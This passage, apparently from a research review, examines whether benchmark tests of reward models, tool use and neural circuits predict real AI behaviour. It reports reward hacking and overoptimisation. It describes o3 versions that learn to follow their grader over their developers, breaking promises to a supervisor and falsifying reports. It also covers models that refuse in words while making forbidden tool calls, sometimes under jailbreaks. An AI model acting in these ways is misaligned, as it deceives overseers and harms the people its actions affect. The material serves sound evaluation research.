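A model's lineage is the series of training stages that produced it. The three reward models from a different lineage were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of its Llama base model. Tulu was built from the same base model through different stages, so even models that share a base model can be mismatched. The three reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-N sampling, but the policies trained with them finished at 54.5 to 56.4, barely above the starting point and well below the other policies.

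The overall correlation therefore depends on which reward models we include. The correlation between benchmark scores and training results is about 0.7 across all 17 reward models, but about −0.7 without the three spoiled ones. For the remaining 14, the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-N results is still about 0.7. The correlation with training results is negative because the most accurate of the 14 were also the mismatched ones, not because accuracy harms training.

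The evidence on lineage comes from only three reward models, all built on the same Llama model. The gap did persist, however, when the team loosened the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

In brain slices, comparisons between two types of cell usually carried over to the intact brain better than absolute numbers did. Here, even comparing reward models by score failed to predict the results of training, and a developer who chose the top-scoring model would have got one of the worst policies.

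### Why the score carries over to selection

Best-of-N sampling closely resembles the benchmark. In both, a reward model has to pick the best answer from a small set, and only the order of the scores matters. The language model that writes the answers doesn't respond to the scores, so a mistake on one prompt has no effect on the next. This is close to what Bechtel and Richardson call a component system, in which each part does the same thing alone as in the whole.

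Training adds a feedback loop in which the reward model's scores change the policy, which then produces different answers for the reward model to score. For example, if the reward model slightly overrates long answers, best-of-N sampling will sometimes return an answer that is too long. Training can make the policy's answers longer in general, including some that are longer than any in the reward model's training data.

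The size of the gaps between scores also matters in training, because it determines how far each update moves the policy, but accuracy doesn't measure it. Of the six parts of RewardBench 2, only Ties takes the size of the gaps into account, using 102 prompts with answers that didn't come from the policy being trained.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when those gaps are small. They define reward variance as the average squared distance between a reward model's scores and their mean, over the answers the policy is likely to write. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still have very low reward variance.

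In an invented case with one prompt and four possible answers, the policy writes A, B and C equally often and almost never writes D.

| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | True quality | Score from reward model X | Score from reward model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One third | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| B | One third | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| C | One third | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| D | Almost none | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

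X ranks all six pairs of answers correctly. Y ranks five correctly but puts C above B. X is the better choice for best-of-N sampling because it always picks the best answer available, while Y picks the wrong one only when the set includes B and C but not A.

In training, the scores for A, B and C matter most, because the policy almost never writes D. The reward variance is about 0.00007 for X and 0.17 for Y. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has one adjustable number that sets its probability, and each update changes that number by

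step size × probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

With a step size of 1, the first update raises the average true quality of the policy's answers from 0.500 to 0.501 under X and to 0.530 under Y. The gain under Y is about 27 times as large, even though Y is less accurate.

Putting the two reward models on the same overall scale would not help much, because nearly all of X's range separates D from the rest. An algorithm could rescale the scores separately for each prompt, but this would also magnify any noise in nearly equal scores. With enough updates, a policy trained with X would learn to write A. But developers often stop after a few passes through the prompts, so a reward model that trains the policy slowly can produce poor results in practice.

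Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the cube root of the reward variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of ten. The result holds for reward measured with either the reward model or the true standard.

They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models, using another reward model as the true standard. They made one perfectly accurate reward model with a low variance of 0.11 by moving the true standard's scores closer together without changing their order. Another, fitted to Pythia's own answers, ranked only 66% of pairs of such answers correctly but had a variance of 0.63. The perfectly accurate reward model improved Pythia more slowly than the less accurate ones.

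After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on answers from other models. These figures appear to rest on only six reward models, one of which the team had designed to be accurate but to make training slow, so they don't show how often accuracy misleads in practice. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The proof and the slow training with the perfectly accurate reward model are stronger evidence.

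High reward variance doesn't guarantee good training results either. When Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores but, because it was inaccurate, not the largest rise in true reward. Which of the four worked best also depended on the policy being trained. Reward variance depends on which answers a policy tends to write, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

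This may help explain why Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models did badly. A reward model from another lineage might distinguish well between answers from models in its own lineage but give nearly equal scores to Tulu's answers. Malik and colleagues did not report the reward variance in those runs, so this explanation is untested.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Low variance makes learning slow, but a reward model can also teach a policy the wrong thing. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied generative reward models, which write out reasons before they choose between two answers. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks:

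| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

The team used each reward model to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same settings. The reward model compared each of the policy's answers with one from another language model, and the policy received +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. The rewards rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, the policy's average score on eight tests rose from 53.9 to 59.1, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed. Nothing in the benchmark results or the rising rewards indicated that this would happen.

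Lai and colleagues then examined the written reasons. In one of their examples, someone has frozen during a presentation and two answers offer advice. The reward model chooses the better answer, which is comforting, but its stated reason is that the answer uses a bulleted list. A benchmark would count this choice as correct, but a policy trained on many such choices could learn to write more lists without becoming more comforting.

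To measure this, the team had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, then checked whether the reward model's reasons matched it. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave mismatched reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The team's fidelity score counts only pairs with both a correct choice and matching reasons. RRM-32B scored 30.6% and Qwen3-14B scored 44.5%, although the two chose correctly about equally often.

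On HelpSteer3, the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.947 with the average performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. Lai and colleagues do not state how many reward models these figures cover, but they describe training with seven. Most of the gap between the two correlations comes from RRM-32B, the one reward model whose policy collapsed. If we leave it out and recalculate from their published results, the correlations are about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. With six reward models, a difference that small could easily be chance.

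In one counterexample from the published results, the team gave Qwen3-14B further training that rewarded only correct choices. Its fidelity on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained with it scored slightly higher, at 59.4 instead of 59.1.

An intervention supports the idea better than the correlations do. The team trained new reward models, rewarding them only when both their choice and their reasons were right. Policies trained with the larger of these models averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 when only the choice was rewarded. For the smaller model, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6. Most of the gain came from tests of general conversation, and the policy trained with the smaller model got worse at following precise instructions, scoring 26.9 instead of 30.3.

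People who compared the reasons in 53 cases mostly agreed with Gemini, but checking reasons against a reference may still reject a valid explanation that differs from it. The reasons a model writes also may not be what determined its choice, so a reward model could learn to write acceptable reasons and still favour lists.

### Overoptimisation

The theory of transfer predicted that a reward model's errors should matter more as training continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before the benchmarks above existed. They needed too many measurements to pay for human judgements, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised against a small reward model and tracked the gold score.

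They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to write a given answer, and averages it over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling it has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

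best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

training: R = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how quickly the score improves at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-n sampling, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β).

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives d = 3.16 and a gold score of only 0.66, although the small reward model scores the chosen answers higher than before. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers per prompt.

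Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a lower β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. The larger of two policies gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point worked much like stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

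One prompt in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top answer was a sentence about a tornado. It scored this far higher than the sponge, but the gold reward model scored it far lower. Out of 30,000, the small model's top answer described a pothole, which the gold reward model scored slightly above the sponge. So the gold reward model had faults too, and the experiment couldn't measure overoptimisation caused by differences between that model and people.

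Some developers train a policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' training formula also fits these methods, with quality measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to reference answers. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization, perhaps because the preferences still cover only some of the answers a policy could write.

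Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much more preference data would help. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation. More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

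Over that range, Aouad and colleagues found that √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in peak gold score for their smallest reward model. Plain log M fitted almost as well for that model, but the difference was clearer for larger ones. They again used a large reward model in place of people. They tested best-of-N sampling and a calculation that imitates ideal training by reweighting the original model's answers, but they did not train policies, so the formula may miss problems that arise only when a policy's weights change.

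Gao and colleagues expected one such problem, that a capable policy might work out how its answers earn rewards and actively exploit this. They thought their own models were too weak to do so, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

### Usefulness and safety

Most of this evidence concerns whether a policy becomes more useful. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model scores refusals and other safe answers highly, but none of the best-of-N tests measured safety, and the training results are a single average over nine tests. Lai and colleagues tested mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. Razin, Gao, Aouad and their co-workers measured the score from another reward model. None of these studies trained policies with reward models that had different safety scores and then counted the policies' unsafe acts.

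Reward models with similar average scores can also differ in safety. Malik and colleagues built reward models on different stages of Tulu. Those built on later stages scored slightly higher overall (68.7, compared with 68.2) but lower on safety (about 86, compared with 89.8).

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, measures behaviour relevant to safety. It tests whether training teaches a policy to do what its grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. A grader is any automated process that scores a policy's answers, such as a reward model. This study used a code grader.

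A policy that follows its developers and one that follows its grader behave the same whenever the developers and the grader favor the same behavior. To tell these policies apart, the team trained two copies of a policy on opposite sets of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, not how AI models behave, so the policy has no example to copy. If the two copies then act differently, the difference shows whether the grader or the leadership has more influence on the policy.

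Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training on tasks such as coding. None had received safety training. In one test, each version has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
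|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A separate test, in which the policy could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An evaluator who tested only in that condition would conclude that training had made the policy more honest.

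The team also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, at four points in training. When the grader and another party wanted different styles, the policy increasingly followed the grader, though the rise was clear in some coding tests and weak or uncertain in others. The policy's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that later versions had just become more responsive to documents in general.

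To check the method, the team trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but in three of four tests it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The team thinks this version hadn't fully learned to favour users. The method may also be somewhat biased towards the grader, although a constant bias wouldn't explain why the gap grew during o3's training.

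Testing the grader alone could not have revealed this change, because it happened in the policy. Even a perfectly accurate grader could train a policy that behaves well only because it expects a reward. The results don't establish how often this happens in released products, since the o3 versions lacked the usual pre-release safety training and the conflict between grader and developers came from invented documents. They also don't show whether a reward model with a higher benchmark score would reduce or worsen the problem, because the team did not compare graders.

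## The same request with and without tools

To test whether a chat model still refuses harmful requests when it has tools, an evaluator can give it the same request twice, first in plain chat and then with tools. The weights are the same both times, so any difference in behaviour comes from the context or from chance.

For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts, half harmful and half benign, covering finance, healthcare, education and law. Each field has five tools, which can do things like start a wire transfer or change a student's grade. The harmful prompts form 384 matched sets of three: a plain chat version, a version with tools, and a "stress" version with tools and extra pressure to comply.

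The team used an AI judge to decide whether each chat answer was a refusal. For the tool versions, a program compared every tool call with a list of 20 forbidden actions, one per tool. For example, looking up a patient's record is forbidden if the call also requests protected health information. The program falsely flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with benign requests.

In one run, a user asked Google's Gemma model to "quietly" pull a patient's record without an access request. Gemma wrote a refusal and a request for the patient's ID number. In the same response, it called the record tool for the protected information, using an invented ID.

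### Conditioned divergence

Gupta and colleagues measured how often chat refusals fail to carry over:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

The calculation includes only requests the model refused in chat, so a low refusal rate in chat doesn't by itself raise or lower this figure. The table gives the results for normal prompts with tools. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

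| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Qwen refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, but when it had tools, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those 289. Llama refused 292 in chat and made an unsafe call on 67 of them when it had tools. An evaluator who saw only the chat results would have rated the two models as about equally safe.

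A model's refusals in chat still partly predicted its behavior with tools. Every model made unsafe tool calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on those it hadn't. The difference was large for Llama, whose rate was half as high on the refused requests, and small for Qwen.

However, Llama's figures are less certain than Qwen's. In later experiments in the same paper, Llama made unsafe calls on 45% to 61% of harmful prompts before the team intervened, compared with 29% in the main comparison. Random sampling is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Qwen's rates were more consistent, at 46% to 54%. The gap between the two models may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

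The stress prompts raised divergence to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral but did not raise it for the other three models, so most of the divergence occurred without them. The system prompt mattered more. Adding safety reminders to a neutral system prompt cut divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

The team reworded each request to suit its setting. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the tool prompts named specific ones, so some of the difference could come from the wording. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the user's words identical, so rewording can't explain the drop in refusals it found. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller relative of the Llama model above, refused 58% of the harmful requests in chat but only 3% when the prompt also included a role, instructions for using tools and a list of tools.

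### Refusing in words while acting

Gupta and colleagues adapted their tools and scoring from an earlier study, *Mind the GAP*, by Cartagena and Teixeira (2026). *Mind the GAP* tested six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in 17,420 runs. About 13,500 of these contained harmful requests, most of them with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The rest were legitimate requests, used as controls.

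Every run in this study included tools, so there were no chat refusals to compare with. Cartagena and Teixeira instead looked for runs where the model refused the request in its final text but had made a forbidden call. Even when the system prompt told models to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, they found 219 such runs, about 5% of the harmful requests with that prompt, spread across all six models. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. The figure for Claude was 7%.

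The 79% for GPT-5.2 and the 52% for Qwen aren't comparable because they measure different things. The within-run measure is useful to someone who monitors a product by reading its answers, because it gives the chance that a run with a written refusal also contains a forbidden action. For someone who has only tested the model in chat, conditioned divergence is the relevant measure. A model that refuses in chat but openly complies when it has tools would raise conditioned divergence without adding within-run contradictions.

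The within-run measure also includes some milder failures. The model makes its tool calls before it writes its final text, so it may read confidential records and then decline to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira still count this as a failure because, in a real system, the query would already have run.

### Safe because it made no call

Cartagena and Teixeira's main safety measure was the share of runs without a forbidden call. With a neutral system prompt, Claude scored 80% and the other five models scored 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool call at all in 74% of its runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek, and a run with no calls automatically counts as safe. The overall rate is

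safe rate = share of runs with no call + (share with a call × safe rate among runs with a call)

For Claude, this is 0.74 + (0.26 × 0.24) = 0.80. For DeepSeek, it is 0.07 + (0.93 × 0.14) = 0.20, within rounding of the published 21%. When Cartagena and Teixeira excluded runs without a tool call, the range across the six models narrowed from 21–80% to 11–24%. They concluded that Claude's lead came mainly from avoiding tools.

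This correction also introduces a bias, because a model may refuse a request by not calling a tool. If Claude refused the most obviously harmful requests this way, the remaining runs are those in which it wasn't cautious enough to refuse at the start. Its 24% safe rate in those runs would then be a poor measure of its general judgement.

An evaluator also needs to know how often a model uses tools for benign requests, to distinguish caution from a general reluctance to use them. Gupta and colleagues reported that Command R7B called a tool for 11% of harmful requests and 40% of benign ones, so it was somewhat selective. But Llama-3.1-70B called one for 83% of benign requests, which suggests that Command R7B's low divergence partly reflects a general reluctance to use tools. Whenever Command R7B called a tool for a harmful request, the call was unsafe.

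DeepSeek's results show how the confound can mislead developers who are choosing a system prompt. A prompt encouraging tool use raised its safe rate from 21% to 50%, but it also made the model use tools less often, with runs without a call rising from 7% to 35%. Among runs with a call, the safe rate rose only from 14% to 22%.

A run without a tool call can also be harmful. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models a tool that fetches a web page and asked them to use a particular page for something harmful. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 8% of these requests, but for 64.5% of the rest it gave a harmful answer from what it had learned in training. An evaluator who counted only harm that followed a tool call would have reported a rate of 8% instead of 67%.

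### Restoring the refusal signal

Researchers can look inside a model for the reason that refusals fail to carry over. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. Gupta and colleagues averaged these lists over harmful chat prompts and over benign ones, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". They scaled it to length 1 and called it r. The strength of the refusal signal in any run is then

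s = h · r

which is larger when h points further in the refusal direction.

The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models. A weaker signal also predicted unsafe calls in all five. In a random pair of runs, one with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

The team then tried a restoration experiment, much as neuroscientists restore natural calcium to a brain slice. While the model processed a request with tools, they reset the signal to its strength in the matching chat run:

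h′ = h + (s_chat − s_tools) × r

If the weaker signal had caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should have prevented them. The table shows the outcomes for calls that were unsafe before the intervention.

| Model | No longer unsafe | Made a safe call instead | Made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Command R7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
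| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |

In every model, most of the improvement came from making no call. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how it acts. To avoid a forbidden action while still making a call, a model must choose a different tool or different settings, and a stronger general tendency to refuse doesn't help it choose.

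The poor recovery has other possible explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions or layers, and the team restored only one. The direction may also be partly wrong. Removing a true refusal signal should make a model refuse less in chat, but removing this direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. In Llama, the signal had barely weakened with tools, so there was little to restore. As with slices, a failed restoration doesn't prove that the restored condition was irrelevant.

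Raising the signal above its natural level prevented more unsafe calls but made the models less useful. In Mistral, one setting cut unsafe calls from 27% of harmful requests to 1%, but tool use for benign requests fell from 51% to 5%. A gentler setting cut unsafe calls to 17% without reducing benign tool use. No setting prevented nearly all the unsafe calls without greatly reducing usefulness.

Pan and colleagues had more success looking for the part of the context that weakened the signal. They added the parts one at a time and measured how well the signal separated harmful requests from benign ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.93 both in plain chat and with a role description. It fell to 0.89 with instructions for using tools, then to 0.74 with the tool specifications, which list each tool's name, purpose and inputs. A chat prompt of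 similar length scored 0.92, so length did not cause the drop.

Tool specifications normally use a structured computer format with brackets and labelled fields. When Pan and colleagues rewrote them as plain text with the same information, the score rose to 0.89. When they kept the format but replaced the meaningful words with nonsense, it reached only 0.78. The format therefore caused most of the drop in score. They suggest that training may have taught models to associate the format with taking action.

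In a test, subtracting the format's average effect from the model's internal activity raised refusals of harmful requests from 5% to 47.5% and reduced harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%. With twice as much subtracted, 77.5% of the outputs were unusable.

They also built a safeguard that has the model first judge each request with the tools described in plain text. If the model approves the request, it continues in the usual structured format. Across four models, the safeguard raised refusals of harmful requests from an average of 24% to 71%. A version that kept the structured format for the judgement reached only 45%, so the extra check accounts for about 21 points of the gain and the change of format for another 26. Judging by the published averages, the share of benign requests handled correctly fell from about 98% to 89%.

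### Training on refusals without tools

Nawal and colleagues also tested whether safety training in plain chat changes what a model does with tools. They trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 benign requests paired with ordinary answers. No example contained a tool. The table shows how often each model called the web-page tool after this training.

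| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Benign requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 51% | 99% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 85% | 30% | 95% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 90% | 28% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 28% | 81% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 99% | 100% |

The first three models called the tool much less often for harmful requests while still using it for nearly all benign ones. This is good evidence that refusal training can carry over to tool calls. Llama-3.2-3B also lost some useful tool use. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool entirely, and Qwen began to produce tool-call text repeatedly, so their results provide little evidence about refusal.

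Nawal and colleagues call this a pilot because they used one recipe and trained each model only once. A repeat with different random settings might succeed or fail on different models. Before this training, 33.6% of the tool calls that the seven models made for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same response. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same kind of contradiction, but the models here were much smaller and the requests used no jailbreaks.

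### Single calls and whole tasks

Evaluators also test a model's skill with tools in isolation. The best-known benchmark is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which originally tested single calls. In an example from *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a user asks for a five-year compound return, and the model has to find the right calculator among its tools and fill in the principal, interest rate and period. Tau-bench and its successor Tau2 instead test whole tasks, in which the model talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's policies and makes a series of calls, for example to change a flight booking.

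Models that do well on single tool calls can still do poorly in longer exchanges. *CoreThink* (2025) reports that some models score over 85% on simple single calls but below 40% when a conversation takes several turns.

*Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test because it compares the same model before and after training on multi-step tasks. Qwen3-8B already scored 95.5% on BFCL's simplest single calls before the training, so that test had almost no room to show improvement, and the score afterwards was 95.0%. Its success rate on whole Tau2 tasks rose from 25% to 74%.

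Newer versions of BFCL include some conversations with several turns, but even the combined score can be misleading. EnvFactory-8B, a model from another team, scored 77.6% on BFCL, close to the 78.6% scored by Hu and colleagues' trained model, and the two tied on the multi-turn part. On Tau2, however, EnvFactory-8B completed 27% of tasks, compared with 74% for Hu and colleagues' model. A developer who saw only the BFCL scores would not have known about this gap. Hu and colleagues' training tasks probably resembled Tau2 more closely than EnvFactory's did, which may explain much of the difference.

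The correlation between BFCL and Tau2 scores is about 0.5 across the 16 models for which Hu and colleagues report both. Most of this correlation comes from the five models they trained themselves. Among the other 11, it is about −0.2, or 0.4 without one model that did unusually badly on BFCL. These figures are imprecise because there are so few models, but they give little reason to choose a model for whole tasks by its BFCL score.

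One reason is simple arithmetic. If a task needs n correct calls and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of completing the task = pⁿ

A model that gets 95% of calls right would complete only 36% of tasks that require 20 calls. At 99%, it would complete 82%. A small difference in single-call accuracy can therefore become a large difference in completed tasks, and a benchmark on which most models score about 95% can't measure such differences well.

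*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tests how errors build up. In the tasks, each tool returns a number that the model must pass to the next tool, and whether the number is odd or even determines which tool comes next. The team scored the same calls twice, once with the model given a correct history before every call and once with the model working from its own earlier calls, including any mistakes.

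On tasks with one call, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70% both with a correct history and with its own. On tasks with six calls, it got 57% of calls right with a correct history and 18% with its own. A test that supplies the correct history would therefore greatly overestimate this model's performance in a real chain of calls.

Most of the loss came from mistakes carrying through the chain of calls rather than from the model getting worse at each step. After one mistake, the model had the wrong number and could not work out the right one, so none of its later calls matched the answer key. When Noorain and colleagues gave credit for continuing correctly from the wrong number, an earlier mistake reduced Llama's accuracy by only about 15%. As in Bechtel and Richardson's component systems, the isolated test measured the part fairly well but did not measure how its errors combine.

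Stronger models lost much less accuracy. Qwen3.6-27B made no mistakes in 298 steps, and Llama-3.3-70B lost about 19% of its accuracy on tasks with six calls. On Tau2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 complete about 85% of tasks. The large gaps therefore appear mainly in small models, though harder tasks could produce them in stronger models too.

Training can also widen the gap between the two kinds of score. In *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on customer-service conversations. When the models were given the correct history, their average success rate at the next step rose from 28.5% to 47.7%. Most of this gain was in written replies, where success rose by 25 points, compared with 6 points for tool calls.

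The team then had the models work through 77 conversations that required tools, using their own earlier replies. Before training, no model finished any of them. Afterwards, the best model finished eight, the second best three, and the other two none. An AI judge that also checked for policy violations and wrong answers passed none of the conversations.

Such low numbers are expected, because a typical conversation in this test had six steps and 0.477⁶ is about 1%. The scoring also accepted only the exact tool calls in the reference conversation, so it could reject a valid alternative. The next-step scores did put the models in the right order, since the only two that finished any conversations had the highest scores. But Laskar and colleagues tested only four models and saw only eight completed conversations.

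Besides getting arithmetic wrong, a model can fail by making tool calls in the wrong order. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a customer wants to change both the address and the items on an order. One model changed the items first, which altered the order's status and blocked the change of address. The first call was valid and ran without an error, so it would have passed a test of that call alone.

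### Mock tools and missing memory

Adding tools restores only part of a real product. Gupta and colleagues recorded the models' tool calls but never ran them, so the models received no results and could not correct a mistake or make it worse. Cartagena and Teixeira's tools did return invented data, but without requiring a login or checking permissions. In four of their six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden.

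Cartagena and Teixeira also tested another part of a product, software that blocks forbidden tool calls and removes personal data from the results. It made the system safer without detectably changing the models' choices. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the software as without it, although the study could have missed a change of less than 10 to 13 percentage points. With a neutral system prompt, the share of runs in which personal data reached the model's answer fell by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model.

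Gupta and colleagues' models also had no memory or planning software, and each run contained a single request. So these tests can't measure interactions such as the one in the earlier invented example, where memory made tools more dangerous. A program that checks one call at a time also can't detect harm from a series of individually harmless calls. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an attack of this kind that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Products in which several AI agents work together add more combinations.

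A model's behaviour can depend on what it assumes about the missing parts. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude recognised a request as a jailbreak and reasoned that it should not help anyone bypass security, but then tried to read four passwords and keys on the grounds that the tools "have their own access controls". Those controls existed in that run and blocked the calls, but in two of the study's three set-ups nothing would have stopped them.

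## Circuits isolated inside neural networks

Researchers can also isolate parts inside the model. In the test that most resembles cutting a brain slice, they ablate everything except a suspected circuit and check whether its behaviour survives. The circuit has to work without signals it normally receives.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer of the network calculates something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it, so the final list is the starting list plus everything the layers have added. The model converts the last token's final list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

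Most layers contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which has thousands of neurons and processes each token separately. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one head's contribution exactly. But the heads and neurons in later layers then receive a changed stream and may produce different outputs.

### What replaces an ablated part

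A researcher who removes a part's output has to replace it with something. Zero ablation uses zeros, which may be far from anything the part normally produces. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over many prompts, which removes information that varies between the prompts but keeps whatever they have in common. Resample ablation uses the part's output from a different prompt, which is a realistic value but may conflict with the current prompt.

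Researchers then measure how much of the behaviour the circuit preserves. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common definition:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

A circuit scores 1 if it performs as well as the full model and 0 if it performs only as well as the fully ablated model. The score is above 1 if the circuit outperforms the full model and below 0 if it does worse than the ablated one.

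In this invented example, the score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of a wrong name, and the full model scores 4.0.

| Ablation | Fully ablated | Circuit A | Circuit B | Faithfulness of A | Faithfulness of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Zero | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A researcher using mean ablation would choose circuit A, and one using zero ablation would choose circuit B. This could happen if A depends on a signal from outside the circuit that the next word should be a name. That signal is the same for every prompt in the test, so mean ablation preserves it and zero ablation deletes it. B might do better under zero ablation because it includes the part that produces the signal.

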